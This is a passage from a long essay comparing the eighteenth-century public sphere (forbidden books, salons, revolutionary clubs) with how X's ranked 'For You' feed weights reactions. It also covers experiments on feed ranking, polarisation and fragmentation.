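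Most news was not checked in this way. Darnton follows a story about Madame du Barry, the mistress of Louis XV, who supposedly called the king "France" and shouted at him in coarse words that his coffee was boiling over. The story began as gossip among courtiers, became a rumour in Paris, appeared in a handwritten newsletter, and was finally printed in a libel, *Anecdotes sur Mme. la comtesse du Barry*. Darnton attributes the book to Mathieu-François Pidansat de Mairobert, who collected such items on scraps of paper and traded them in cafés. Readers of the book could not find out who had heard the remark.

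Courtiers could also fabricate popular opinion. A contemporary described a courtier who put reports of royal orgies into verse and had servants spread the verses as far as the markets. The noblemen who had written them then whispered them at Versailles, claiming to repeat what the common people were saying.

### Forbidden best-sellers

Darnton ranked the du Barry book second among illegal best-sellers in *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995). He based the ranking on the number of copies that a sample of French dealers ordered, using the archive of the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a Swiss publisher and wholesaler that smuggled books into France. Dealers ordered banned books of every kind as "philosophical" works, which makes them easy to identify in the letters.

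Darnton had reasons to think that the Swiss firm's customers were not unusual, which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained in 1995. Publishers commonly exchanged books sheet for sheet, so they ended up with similar stocks. Booksellers could not return unsold copies, so they tended to order a few copies of many titles. Darnton also found that his results broadly agreed with lists of books confiscated by the Paris customs, inventories from police raids and the secret catalogues of other Swiss publishers. The rankings suggest that buyers of forbidden books wanted more than pornography. The top title was *The Year 2440*, a utopian novel by Mercier, the author who had asked whether the public existed. The Baron d'Holbach's *System of Nature*, a long and gruelling defence of atheism, ranked third.

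Simon Burrows set out to build a database of the same firm's trade because he accepted Darnton's assumptions, but the database changed his mind. Burrows reports in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (2017) that the firm dealt mainly in Swiss and Protestant books. Experienced dealers ordered from its catalogues, so their orders reflect what they thought it could supply as well as what their customers wanted. Darnton's table also combines twenty-five years of data, even though French measures of 1777 and 1783 closed the border to most pirated editions and libertine books.

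Burrows agrees with Darnton and Chartier that about half the books sold in France were in some way illegal, but he calculates that well over three quarters of the illegal ones were piracies. He estimates that just under 3 million libertine books entered circulation in France in the last twenty years of the old regime, when printers across Europe produced 50 to 60 million books in French. From 1777, the government let booksellers legalize their pirated stock by having it stamped. In Besançon, a town of 32,000 people, inspectors recorded 18,730 copies of *L'Ange conducteur*, a prayer manual first published in 1681. The most frequently pirated and reprinted titles were nearly all religious, apart from a Latin primer and a book of ready-made sums.

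These lists are biased too, because booksellers would not have submitted forbidden books, such as atheist treatises, to an inspector for stamping. Burrows's records therefore cannot be used to compare the circulation of forbidden books and prayer books. His figure of 3 million comes from a chain of estimates. Even if it is too low by half, most French readers were not mainly reading attacks on the Church and the Crown, and much of what they read was for private devotion rather than public debate.

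### Did the libels turn people against the king?

Darnton thinks the forbidden books did not call for a revolution but stripped the monarchy of its legitimacy, and that libels did this most effectively. His example is the controller-general Calonne, who in 1787 proposed a tax reform that might have solved the Crown's financial problems. Darnton argues that scurrilous pamphlets and old stories about the sex life of Louis XV turned public opinion against Calonne.

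Chartier disputed this in *The Cultural Origins of the French Revolution* (1991). He argued that we can't learn how people read books by counting copies. A reader could enjoy the coffee story without believing it, or believe it and still revere the king. Chartier gave more weight to slower changes. Over the century, families paid for fewer masses for the dead and fewer people entered religious life. As books became smaller, cheaper and more common, readers also treated all print with less reverence, including books that supported the king. In his account, this loss of reverence came before the libels and helped to sell them.

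Darnton argued in The New York Review of Books that Chartier's book didn't clearly explain how the king in particular lost his sacred character, and that it fell back on "spontaneous reactions of the man in the street" without offering documents for them. The complaint is fair, but Darnton's own case is still missing evidence too.

A book that nobody could buy before 1789 could not have prepared anybody for the Revolution. Burrows found that the Swiss firm first traded a libel against Marie-Antoinette in May 1790, and that French customs first seized one on 7 July 1789, a week before the fall of the Bastille. A dealer had ordered two others earlier, but nobody had ever written them. This refutes the popular theory that pornography about the queen brought down the monarchy, but the books about Louis XV and du Barry may still have contributed, since people certainly bought those before the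 Revolution.

Records of what people said would be better still. Darnton studied police spies' reports of 179 conversations in 29 Paris cafés between 1726 and 1729, and found that the talk sounded favourable to the monarchy. A similar set from the 1780s might show whether customers had become hostile and whether they repeated stories from the libels. The spies had their own reasons for reporting sedition, so a historian would need to compare similar sets of reports. The grievance lists of 1789 are less selective. Chartier noticed some disenchantment in them compared with those of 1614, but their writers still praised the king as the father of his people, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Darnton's claim.

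Chartier has the stronger argument on method, because circulation alone cannot show that the libels persuaded their readers. The libels may still have had an effect, and nobody has shown otherwise. People who study feeds face the same problem when they infer from views or shares that users changed their minds.

### Who took part

Later research has found few members of the bourgeoisie in the public that Habermas called bourgeois. Gestrich (2006), in *The Public Sphere and the Habermas Debate*, reports that nobles, civil servants, academics and priests filled the reading clubs, salons and masonic lodges of Germany, France, Italy and, to some extent, Britain. The historian Tim Blanning compared this public to Noah's Ark rather than a merchant ship. The public was not especially opposed to the state either. In late eighteenth-century Bavaria, officials led much of the debate on reform, and the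 censors tolerated criticism as long as it did not attack the ruler personally.

Nobles and commoners did sit down together, which supports the claim that these circles disregarded status. But Darnton recalls that when Rousseau arrived at the salon of Madame de Bezenval, he was shown to the servants' quarters. Clubs could also become a way of acquiring status. In *Nations, Publics, and Political Cultures*, Eley describes the German town clubs of the early nineteenth century, with names like "Harmony". In a town of some 6,000 people, such a club might have thirty members, who admitted newcomers only by election and saw themselves as the natural leaders of everybody else.

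Habermas acknowledged that people needed property and education to enter the public, but reading extended further down the social scale. Burrows cites studies of Parisian estates from around 1780 in which about 35 per cent of labourers and 40 per cent of domestic servants left books, though owning a book did not give a servant any say in forming public opinion.

Women's position is harder to describe, because they were prominent in some of the public's most famous institutions. Joan Landes argued in *Women and the Public Sphere in the Age of the French Revolution* (1988) that their exclusion was built into the new public, rather than a failure to live up to its principles. Aristocratic women had exercised influence at court and in the salons. Rousseau and others attacked this influence as artificial and corrupting, and contrasted it with the plain speech of male citizens whose wives stayed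 at home. In Landes's view, the new public came to define reason and the general interest as masculine, so including women later would require more than formally admitting them.

Dena Goodman replied, in a 1992 article and in *The Republic of Letters* (1994), that Landes had misplaced the line between public and private. Landes set a male public against a female private life, whereas Habermas's public consisted of private persons, as distinct from the state. Salons were part of that public, and women governed them. Hostesses such as Marie-Thérèse Geoffrin, Julie de Lespinasse and Suzanne Necker chose the guests, guided the conversation and stopped quarrels, so ambitious writers could disagree and still come back the next week. Goodman linked the violence of the 1780s pamphlets to the decline of the great salons.

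The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a hostess could have authority over a conversation in which men did most of the talking, and lose it when men moved the conversation elsewhere. But Goodman's argument depends on the salons having been places of serious debate. Antoine Lilti argued in 2005 that they belonged mainly to aristocratic hospitality, and that writers came to dine and to find patrons. If he is right, Goodman has shown only that women moderated polite society.

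Arlette Farge looked for the opinions of people who never entered a salon. Habermas had mentioned a plebeian public sphere that had been suppressed, and Farge reasoned in *Subversive Words* (1992) that it must therefore have existed. She searched diaries, Bastille files, police reports and an illegal Jansenist newspaper. She found that the government denied ordinary people any right to opinions on public affairs, yet paid many informers to find out what those opinions were. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books complained that she rarely reports anyone's actual words, and that her findings often amount to people everywhere calling a minister an imbecile. This seriously weakens her account of what the poor thought, though she gives much better evidence that the Crown worried about it.

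In "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990), the philosopher Nancy Fraser doubted that people can set status aside by pretending it does not exist. She argued that the pretence helps the dominant group, because the manners of good discussion are usually its own. She thought it better to bring the inequality into the open. She also questioned whether one public is better than several. People excluded from the dominant public form what she called subaltern counterpublics, with their own media and topics, where they can find words for their situation. Her example was American feminism, whose journals, bookshops and conferences spread terms such as "sexism" and "date rape". Feminists then took these terms into the wider debate and changed it.

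The Jansenists' underground newspaper played a similar role for religious dissenters, though some of their allies were powerful magistrates. Fraser's argument weakens the case for the condition of shared topics, because an ignored group needs somewhere to discuss what nobody else will. But she values counterpublics partly because their members return to argue with outsiders, and her defence does not cover a group whose members never do.

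Habermas answered his critics in a preface to the 1990 German edition. He granted that he had neglected women's exclusion, and that it differed in kind from the exclusion of poor men because it shaped both the family and the public. He also accepted that popular culture had been an independent force, not just an echo of the educated public, and that he had been too gloomy about modern mass audiences. Gestrich notes that Habermas still thought the core of his historical argument stood. He pointed to the women's movement, which had turned the bourgeois public's own principles against it.

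### The press and the clubs after 1789

The Revolution soon tested those principles. In August 1789 the National Assembly declared the free communication of ideas one of the most precious rights of man, and by the end of the year well over a hundred new papers had appeared in Paris. Political clubs spread even further. The Paris Jacobins at first charged 24 livres a year, a few weeks' wages for a labourer, but the Cordeliers Club asked for a few coins and let women attend. By 1794 more than 5,000 towns and villages had a political society, and the French had opened public debate to more people in five years than in the whole century before.

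The opening did not last. In May 1793 women in Paris founded the Society of Revolutionary Republican Women, and on 30 October the Convention, the elected assembly that ruled France, banned all women's clubs. The deputy who proposed the ban told his colleagues that women should not exercise political rights. The ban clearly illustrates Landes's argument.

The new authorities also took up the old government's methods. After the king's overthrow in August 1792, they closed the royalist newspapers and sent the royalist editor Durozoy to the guillotine. The interior minister, Roland, received public money to spread approved writings through a "bureau of public spirit". The War Ministry later bought huge numbers of copies of Hébert's radical paper, *Père Duchesne*, for the troops.

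Those in power during the Terror of 1793 and 1794 acted on the single version of public opinion that Ozouf had identified, and treated critics as enemies of the people. In the summer of 1793, the writer Olympe de Gouges printed a poster proposing that the French vote on their form of government. The revolutionary court sentenced her to death for it that November. The journalist Camille Desmoulins, an old ally of Robespierre, called for clemency in his paper, the *Vieux Cordelier*. When Robespierre proposed at the Jacobin Club that the offending issues be burned, Desmoulins replied, quoting Rousseau, that burning is not answering. He was guillotined in April 1794. A law passed that June made death the only penalty for enemies of the people, including anyone who had tried to mislead opinion.

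### The six conditions before 1800

The eighteenth-century public sphere did not meet Habermas's principle of open access. Poverty and illiteracy kept out most of the population, and laws or club rules kept out most women. The great expansion of access in France from 1789 to 1793 is the best evidence that the principle had consequences, but the Convention reversed it for women within a few years.

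The eighteenth-century public sphere also lacked independence from state and market. The French monarchy employed nearly 200 censors and could ruin a foreign newspaper by barring it from the mail. In 1746 a police spy reported that people commonly believed France was paying the *Gazette d'Amsterdam*'s author. The historian Jeremy Popkin, whom Maza cites, found that the muckraking pamphleteers of the 1780s were either fairly prosperous or in the pay of wealthy patrons. Publishers chose scandal because it sold. A company that ranks posts by what holds users' attention follows the same commercial practice, so if its failure is new, that is because of its scale and method.

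The public only partly disregarded status. Salons and lodges brought nobles and commoners together on terms that would have been strange at court, but the guests were already a select group and knew one another's rank.

People could be held to account for their claims in some kinds of print but not in others. Lawyers signed their briefs, and an opponent could reply to their factual claims within weeks. Readers could not question the author of an anonymous libel in the same way, or trace a rumour to the courtier who started it. During the Terror, people could still reply, but they risked death. Still, every libel and rumour came from a person, and the police often found him.

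Public opinion influenced those in power more reliably than it represented the public. Melton, in *The Rise of the Public in Enlightenment Europe*, quotes Louis XVI writing that he must always consult public opinion because "it is never wrong". Ministers gained and lost office because of public opinion, but the opinion they feared came from a small part of the population, and courtiers and lawyers had manufactured some of it.

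The eighteenth-century public largely met only the condition of shared topics, and only among people who followed public affairs. Readers in Paris and the provinces knew about the same trials and the same royal accounts, and they argued over matters that the Crown had reserved for itself. The topic was often a scandal over a necklace or a mistress, but a magistrate and a minister's clerk who disagreed about Cardinal de Rohan at least had the same case in mind. A feed that showed each of them a different case would take away the shared topics, the condition that the old public came closest to meeting.

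## How ranked feeds decide who is heard

A social media platform works in two stages, much like the lion's head at Button's Coffee House. Almost anyone can post, and software then selects and orders the posts each user sees.

At the first stage, social media come close to meeting the condition of open access, and closer than any eighteenth-century public did. Users don't have to pay a fee like the Jacobins' 24 livres, win a club election or find a printer willing to risk imprisonment in the Bastille. The second stage determines how much that access matters, because a post that no one sees adds nothing to a discussion. It also determines how far platforms meet the condition of disregard of status.

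The social network X, called Twitter until July 2023, is useful for examining the second stage because the company has published much of its ranking code. Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, released part of the code in 2023. According to Social Media Today, the release left out various elements, and Musk did not keep a promise to update it. In May 2026, X described its new ranking process step by step, and on 13 August it added the numerical weights it uses.

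### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the software looks up what they have recently liked, replied to or shared, and which accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from recent posts by those accounts and from the platform as a whole. To search the whole platform, the software turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, this produces a few thousand candidates.

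Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates how likely the user is to have each of several reactions to each remaining post. X (2026) lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, choosing "not interested" and reporting the post to moderators. The August code makes about sixty such predictions for each post.

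X's engineers built the ranking network to score each candidate post against the user's history alone. A post's score therefore stays the same whatever else is in the batch, and X can store it for reuse. This design also means the network cannot compare posts that argue opposite sides of the same question when it scores them.

The software combines the predictions into one score:

Score = Σ (weight of a reaction × probability that this user reacts that way)

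When scoring posts, X gives positive weights to reactions it wants more of and negative weights to reactions such as blocking or reporting. After some adjustments, the software keeps the fifty best posts, checks them for spam, violence and the like, and shows the user thirty-five. If several posts from one conversation remain, it keeps only the highest-scoring one, so a user who does not open the conversation may see a claim without the reply to it. X may then move posts again so that advertisements appear next to material that advertisers consider safe.

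### A reasoned argument and an insult

Suppose a council votes to close the town's swimming pool. One resident posts a short argument, with figures for both, that a new boiler would cost less than three years of bussing schoolchildren to the next town. Another calls the councillors crooks and anyone who voted for them a halfwit. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports the weights in the table, which are X's own from August 2026. The probabilities are invented for one imaginary user who follows both residents.

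| Predicted reaction | Weight | Argument: probability | Argument: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
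| Score | | | 0.056 | | 0.097 |

The insult scores higher because this user is ten times as likely to reply to it, even though the user is less likely to like it, six times as likely to choose "not interested" and ten times as likely to report it. The user may want to reply only to say that the insult is stupid, but the formula gives every reply the same weight, whether it is agreement, correction or abuse.

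After the August release, many people concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. According to Antipov, X says the negative weights are so large because the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

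The result in the table is easily reversed. X also gives 0.004 points for every second it expects the user to spend on a post. If it expects twenty seconds on the argument and five on the insult, the argument scores 0.136 and the insult 0.117, so the argument ranks higher. (*A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that this simple arithmetic may not match how the live system treats reading time.) But X can add 15 to the reply weight when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is not itself a reply or repost. If both residents' posts get that bonus, the argument scores 0.196 and the insult 0.717.

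X also keeps changing the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, reports that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. With those two changes and the other weights unchanged, the argument and the insult score nearly the same, at 0.062 and 0.068. The 2023 release had favoured replies much more strongly. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cites a former Facebook data scientist's reading that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75.

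The formula does not favor insults as such, but it has no term for whether a post is true, gives reasons or answers what somebody else has said. A reasoned argument can rank high if readers linger over it or send it to friends. It scores almost nothing if someone reads it in eight seconds, is persuaded and puts the phone away. In Habermas's terms, the feed treats every post as strategic action, because it ranks posts by their predicted effect, whatever grounds they offer.

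X has tried to limit the damage. In October, Musk announced two changes that would reduce the feed's reliance on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X also labels posts that seem to fish for replies. According to Mick, X describes the label as meaning that predicted replies to such posts do not count, but he could not confirm that this rule was already in force because one switch is missing from the public code. He also reads the code as keeping any post that X has labelled an insult out of the feeds of people who do not follow its author. If the label works as intended, the second resident's post would reach only that resident's own followers. These moderation rules remove certain posts or their points, but they do not help the first resident's boiler figures reach more people.

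### Rank, money and acquaintance

The 2023 version of Twitter's feed openly breached the condition that status be disregarded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* found that the formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Eighteenth-century circles at least pretended that wealth did not count during the discussion, whereas Twitter sold higher ranking by monthly subscription. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, adds that earlier versions favored Musk's own posts.

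X now says that it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, along with most of its other rules of thumb, and that the transformer learns relevance from users' behaviour. Neither its description nor the walkthrough mentions a bonus for subscribers, though the software still looks up whether an author is verified. Leibniz-HBI argues that the preferences have moved into the model, because populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of quick reactions through insults and disinformation, and a model trained on reactions learns to promote those accounts. This is a plausible explanation of how bias could survive without a written rule, but the published weights can't confirm it, because they show what X rewards and not which authors the model predicts will earn the reward.

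The rules that remain visible mostly concern who follows whom. X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, and applies the same discount to replies and reposts by people the user does follow. Strangers' posts also have to pass 26 visibility checks that posts from followed accounts skip, including a spam test that X deliberately made strict. The reasoning is that wrongly hiding a post does more harm when the user has chosen to follow its author. A person with ten thousand followers therefore starts every discussion with ten thousand readers whose feeds apply the milder rules, while a newcomer starts with hardly any. Writers likewise had an easier time in a salon if the hostess already knew them.

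X gives newcomers some help. Under the August rules, it could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, if the post had been shown fewer than 1,000 times. According to Mick, by December X tried new posts by anyone with fewer than 50,000 followers in this way, but only on people who read the post's language. X also holds back prolific authors, which the old coffee houses did not do. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent.

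Ranking can also cut off an audience without restricting anyone's right to speak. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimated the effects of three changes to Facebook's feed, in 2016, 2018 and 2021, each of which favoured personal or conversational posts over those of publishers. The 2018 change had an immediate and lasting effect on the share of political posts in users' feeds, although the number of political posts barely changed. Jenkins (2026), in *Reprogramming the Public Sphere*, cites a finding that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024 while reactions to other pages rose. News organisations could still post as freely as before. The French Crown had a comparable power when it barred a foreign newspaper from the mail, since the paper could still print freely.

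Unlike the newspaper's owner, who knew about the ban, authors on a ranked feed usually can't tell whether software has demoted them or readers have lost interest. In August, X began testing a tool that shows a random group of users, with accounts at least a year old, which labels may have limited their posts over the past month. The tool gives authors something to dispute, but it doesn't show them a post's score or which posts ranked above it.

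### Experiments on live feeds

In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on the best-known experiment on how ranked feeds affect people. They recruited more than 20,000 users on each platform and, for three months around the US presidential election, switched a random portion of them from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the latest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abusive language. Their political attitudes, knowledge and feelings about the other party did not change measurably. In a companion study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

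In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one. Many readers had taken the studies, published in 2023, as clearing the algorithm of blame, but the results apply only to the feed as it stood in those weeks, and Meta could change it again without telling anyone. The objection doesn't show that Facebook's normal feed polarized anybody.

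Later researchers worked without a platform's help. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. It collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts that the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order without knowing which feed each came from.

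The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). Among political posts alone, authors expressed more anger, by 0.75, which is a large effect. Readers felt slightly worse about their opponents after the ranked posts, by 0.17. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and Milli and colleagues measured how they felt after each post, a feeling that may fade within hours.

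In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested for a more lasting effect by using a browser extension to rearrange X's feed as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and counted posts with at least four as hostile. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study, with three days of the normal feed and seven of the altered one. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, it added hostile posts.

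Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate shifts of this size with about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the margin of error for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The result still matters because the order of the posts alone changed how people felt about their opponents. Both groups kept the same accounts and friends, and nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, by about five points out of 100, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

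The experiments did not significantly change how often people liked or reposted, or how long they stayed. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This qualifies the swimming pool example, where the insult ranked higher because of an invented reply rate. Feeds may carry more hostility partly because political posts do well and about a third of those in these feeds were hostile, rather than because hostility itself draws more engagement.

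In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason why switching the algorithm off changed so little in 2020. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the ranked one, so the experiment tested the effect of switching in each direction.

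Users who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about opponents. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between the two groups by the ranked feed's effect on whom people followed. It promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, and users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after moving to the chronological feed, so they continued to see the activists' posts.

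If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect much, since their participants had already used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues' result comes from X under Musk before the 2026 redesign, so it cannot show that ranked feeds in general push people to the right. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have been unusual. But the explanation applies to any platform where the algorithm influences which accounts people follow.

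*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that the chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, an effect visible only in the network as a whole, whereas Gauthier and colleagues had measured individuals. A feed could therefore change who talks to whom without changing each person's survey answers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 adults, recruited between July and October 2024, to their platform's usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, four that aimed to reduce polarization and one that added news. The researchers conclude that such rankings can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. Together with Piccardi and colleagues' result, this weakens the argument that a platform must choose between its income and a less hostile feed.

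### What users chose

Perhaps the software causes none of this. People follow the accounts they like, and a feed that shows angry politics to people who follow angry politicians is giving them what they chose. Research on YouTube lends this objection some weight. Studies found that viewers of extreme channels often arrived through their own subscriptions or through links from other sites, although many people had suspected that the site's recommendations led them there step by step.

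Milli and colleagues designed their study to address this objection. Both sets of posts came from the same users at the same moment, and the chronological set contained only accounts the user had chosen to follow, so that choice doesn't explain the extra anger in the ranked set. Users might still want the angrier posts but have no way to pick them out individually, so the researchers asked them, for each post, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political posts.

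Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed. Both findings can be true, because people often stop to look at things they would rather not have seen. Someone who replies to a lie about vaccines to refute it also gives the software evidence that they reply to such lies. By contrast, a Parisian who queued for a lawyer's brief had asked for it by name, and objecting to it did not bring him more briefs like it.

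What users would choose for themselves strengthens the objection. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the posts that person most wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own camp fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Each participant had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and people might have welcomed courteous opponents if more had been available. Still, the result complicates the hope of repairing the public sphere by giving users more control. Users would probably be more comfortable but hear fewer of the people who disagree with them, which could affect whether citizens still share the same topics.

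Over a longer period, users' choices and the feed's ranking are hard to separate, as the activists' new followers in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment show. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranked feed may have introduced users to some of the accounts in their chronological feed, which was the baseline. People who post also adapt to the ranking. If they learn that angry posts reach more people, they write more of them, and more of them appear in the chronological feed as well. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect this, because everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking. Users' choices explain part of what appears in a feed, but the studies so far can't be used to measure how much.

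### Who gives reasons and who replies

These experiments mostly measure how people feel about their opponents, which is only loosely connected with what Habermas asked for. A citizen can dislike the other party and still answer its arguments, so deliberative quality needs its own measure. Researchers used to measure it by having people read and code every comment, which limited them to small samples.

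Puschmann et al. (2026) used a language model to analyze 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. They compared several models and chose the one that best balanced accuracy against the computing power required. They used it to detect classic signs of deliberation, such as reasons and civility, and also forms of expression that Habermas's critics wanted to include, such as storytelling and emotion.

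Public speakers mostly wrote comments that were civil, reasoned, constructive and concerned with the common good. Other users were more often uncivil, showed more humour and more negative emotion, and engaged with one another more. A press officer may argue well without addressing anyone's objections, and two strangers trading sarcastic remarks about heat pumps may answer each other without giving reasons.

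The pattern recalls Nancy Fraser's argument that the manners considered good in discussion are usually those of the dominant group. If a platform tried to improve debate by ranking comments only on civility and reasons, it would tend to favor people who already hold a public position, which would weaken Habermas's condition that participants disregard status. X's ranking, which gives heavy weight to replies, has the opposite bias. It rewards the back-and-forth that ordinary users are better at, along with the abuse that often comes with it.

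Puschmann and colleagues did not compare ranked comments with unranked ones, so their figures describe how people argued on X about one subject in one language. Ranking may have had little to do with how they argued. Public speakers have reputations to protect and often have staff to help with wording, so they would probably write more politely than other people on any platform. The lawyers of the 1770s, who signed their briefs, also reasoned more carefully than writers of anonymous libels.

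## Whether citizens still attend to the same matters

Two strangers who trade sarcastic remarks about heat pumps roughly meet the condition of shared topics, because both are talking about heat pumps. The eighteenth-century public came closer to meeting this condition than it came to meeting any of the other five. Habermas needs it because he thinks political argument consists of contradiction. If one citizen says the new sewage works will cost too much and another replies that the buses are always late, they haven't contradicted each other, and a government learns little about either matter. Citizens also vote separately for a parliament that has to decide one list of questions for everybody, so something has to bring those questions to everyone's attention first.

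In Habermas's account, newspapers and broadcasters directed citizens' attention to the same matters. Their communication was public because it dealt with topics of common interest and professionals had checked it, and it didn't matter much that a few people wrote and millions only read. He thinks the serious national papers still indirectly direct the attention of people who never open them, because television news takes its main topics from those papers. Trenz (2023), in *The theory of the public sphere as a cognitive theory*, describes two opposite movements. The public sphere scatters attention over more and more subjects and speakers, but it also condenses the resulting noise into a few opinions that people recognise and can answer.

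Editors who choose the common topics also choose what to leave out. Nancy Fraser argued for having several publics because "date rape" became a public topic only after feminists had worked out the term among themselves. So the condition requires some place where a topic that starts in a small group can reach everyone else, but it can't require everyone to read the same front page every day.

### The fragmentation hypothesis

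Habermas thinks digital networks weaken the shared public sphere in two ways. Conversations spread across borders to anyone interested in a subject, while groups that form around a subject or a person close themselves to outsiders. Both draw attention away from the national press and broadcasters, which had focused on the national government because it had the power to act. He expects a growing minority to retreat into these closed groups.

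His figures mostly concern print. Besides the recent collapse in the reach of German newspapers and magazines, he cites a much longer decline in daily newspaper reading, from 69 per cent of Germans in 1964 to 33 per cent in 2015. Readers spent 38 minutes a day on newspapers in 1980, but only 15 minutes on newspapers and magazines together in 2020. Online reading didn't make up the difference. Germans spent 18 minutes a day on digital texts, only six of them on newspapers and magazines. Across the European Union, daily use of social media rose from 18 per cent in 2010 to 48 per cent at the end of 2019.

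These figures measure which media people use and for how long, not which topics they follow. Someone who cancels a newspaper and watches the evening news instead may still hear about the same budget and the same strike. Habermas partly concedes this when he infers from the stability of television and radio that they give reliable and sufficiently varied political information to at least three quarters of the EU's voters. Taken at face value, that would mean that most Europeans still met the same topics in 2019. He also cites distrust, noting that 41 per cent of respondents doubted that their national media were free from political and economic influence and 79 per cent said they had come across distorted or false news. But people can distrust the news and still follow it.

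He admitted that he lacked the data to test the hypothesis, and newer surveys of media use only partly help. The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report*. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54 per cent had used social media or video networks for news, 52 per cent television and 51 per cent news organisations' own websites and apps. Social media led for the first time, but only narrowly, and an average over 48 markets can't be compared directly with the EU's figures. A clip from a broadcaster's bulletin also counts as social video if someone watches it on YouTube, so even a complete move to platforms would not prove that people had stopped seeing the same news.

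### Echo chambers and overlapping audiences

Researchers on both sides of this dispute use two terms that people often confuse. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for a group whose members mostly hear their own views repeated. The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 for the narrowed view of the world that personalising software gives users, whether or not they want it. Habermas writes of "self-enclosed echo chambers" as if they plainly existed.

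Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia, disputes this in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019). He argues that writers defined both terms so loosely that almost any cluster of like-minded accounts seemed to confirm them. Social media users prefer people who agree with them, but they also follow relatives, colleagues and football clubs, so they keep running into other views. The most partisan users often follow mainstream news closely in order to attack it. In his view, the real problem is that people see the other side's arguments and reject them without considering them, and blaming the software distracts from asking why.

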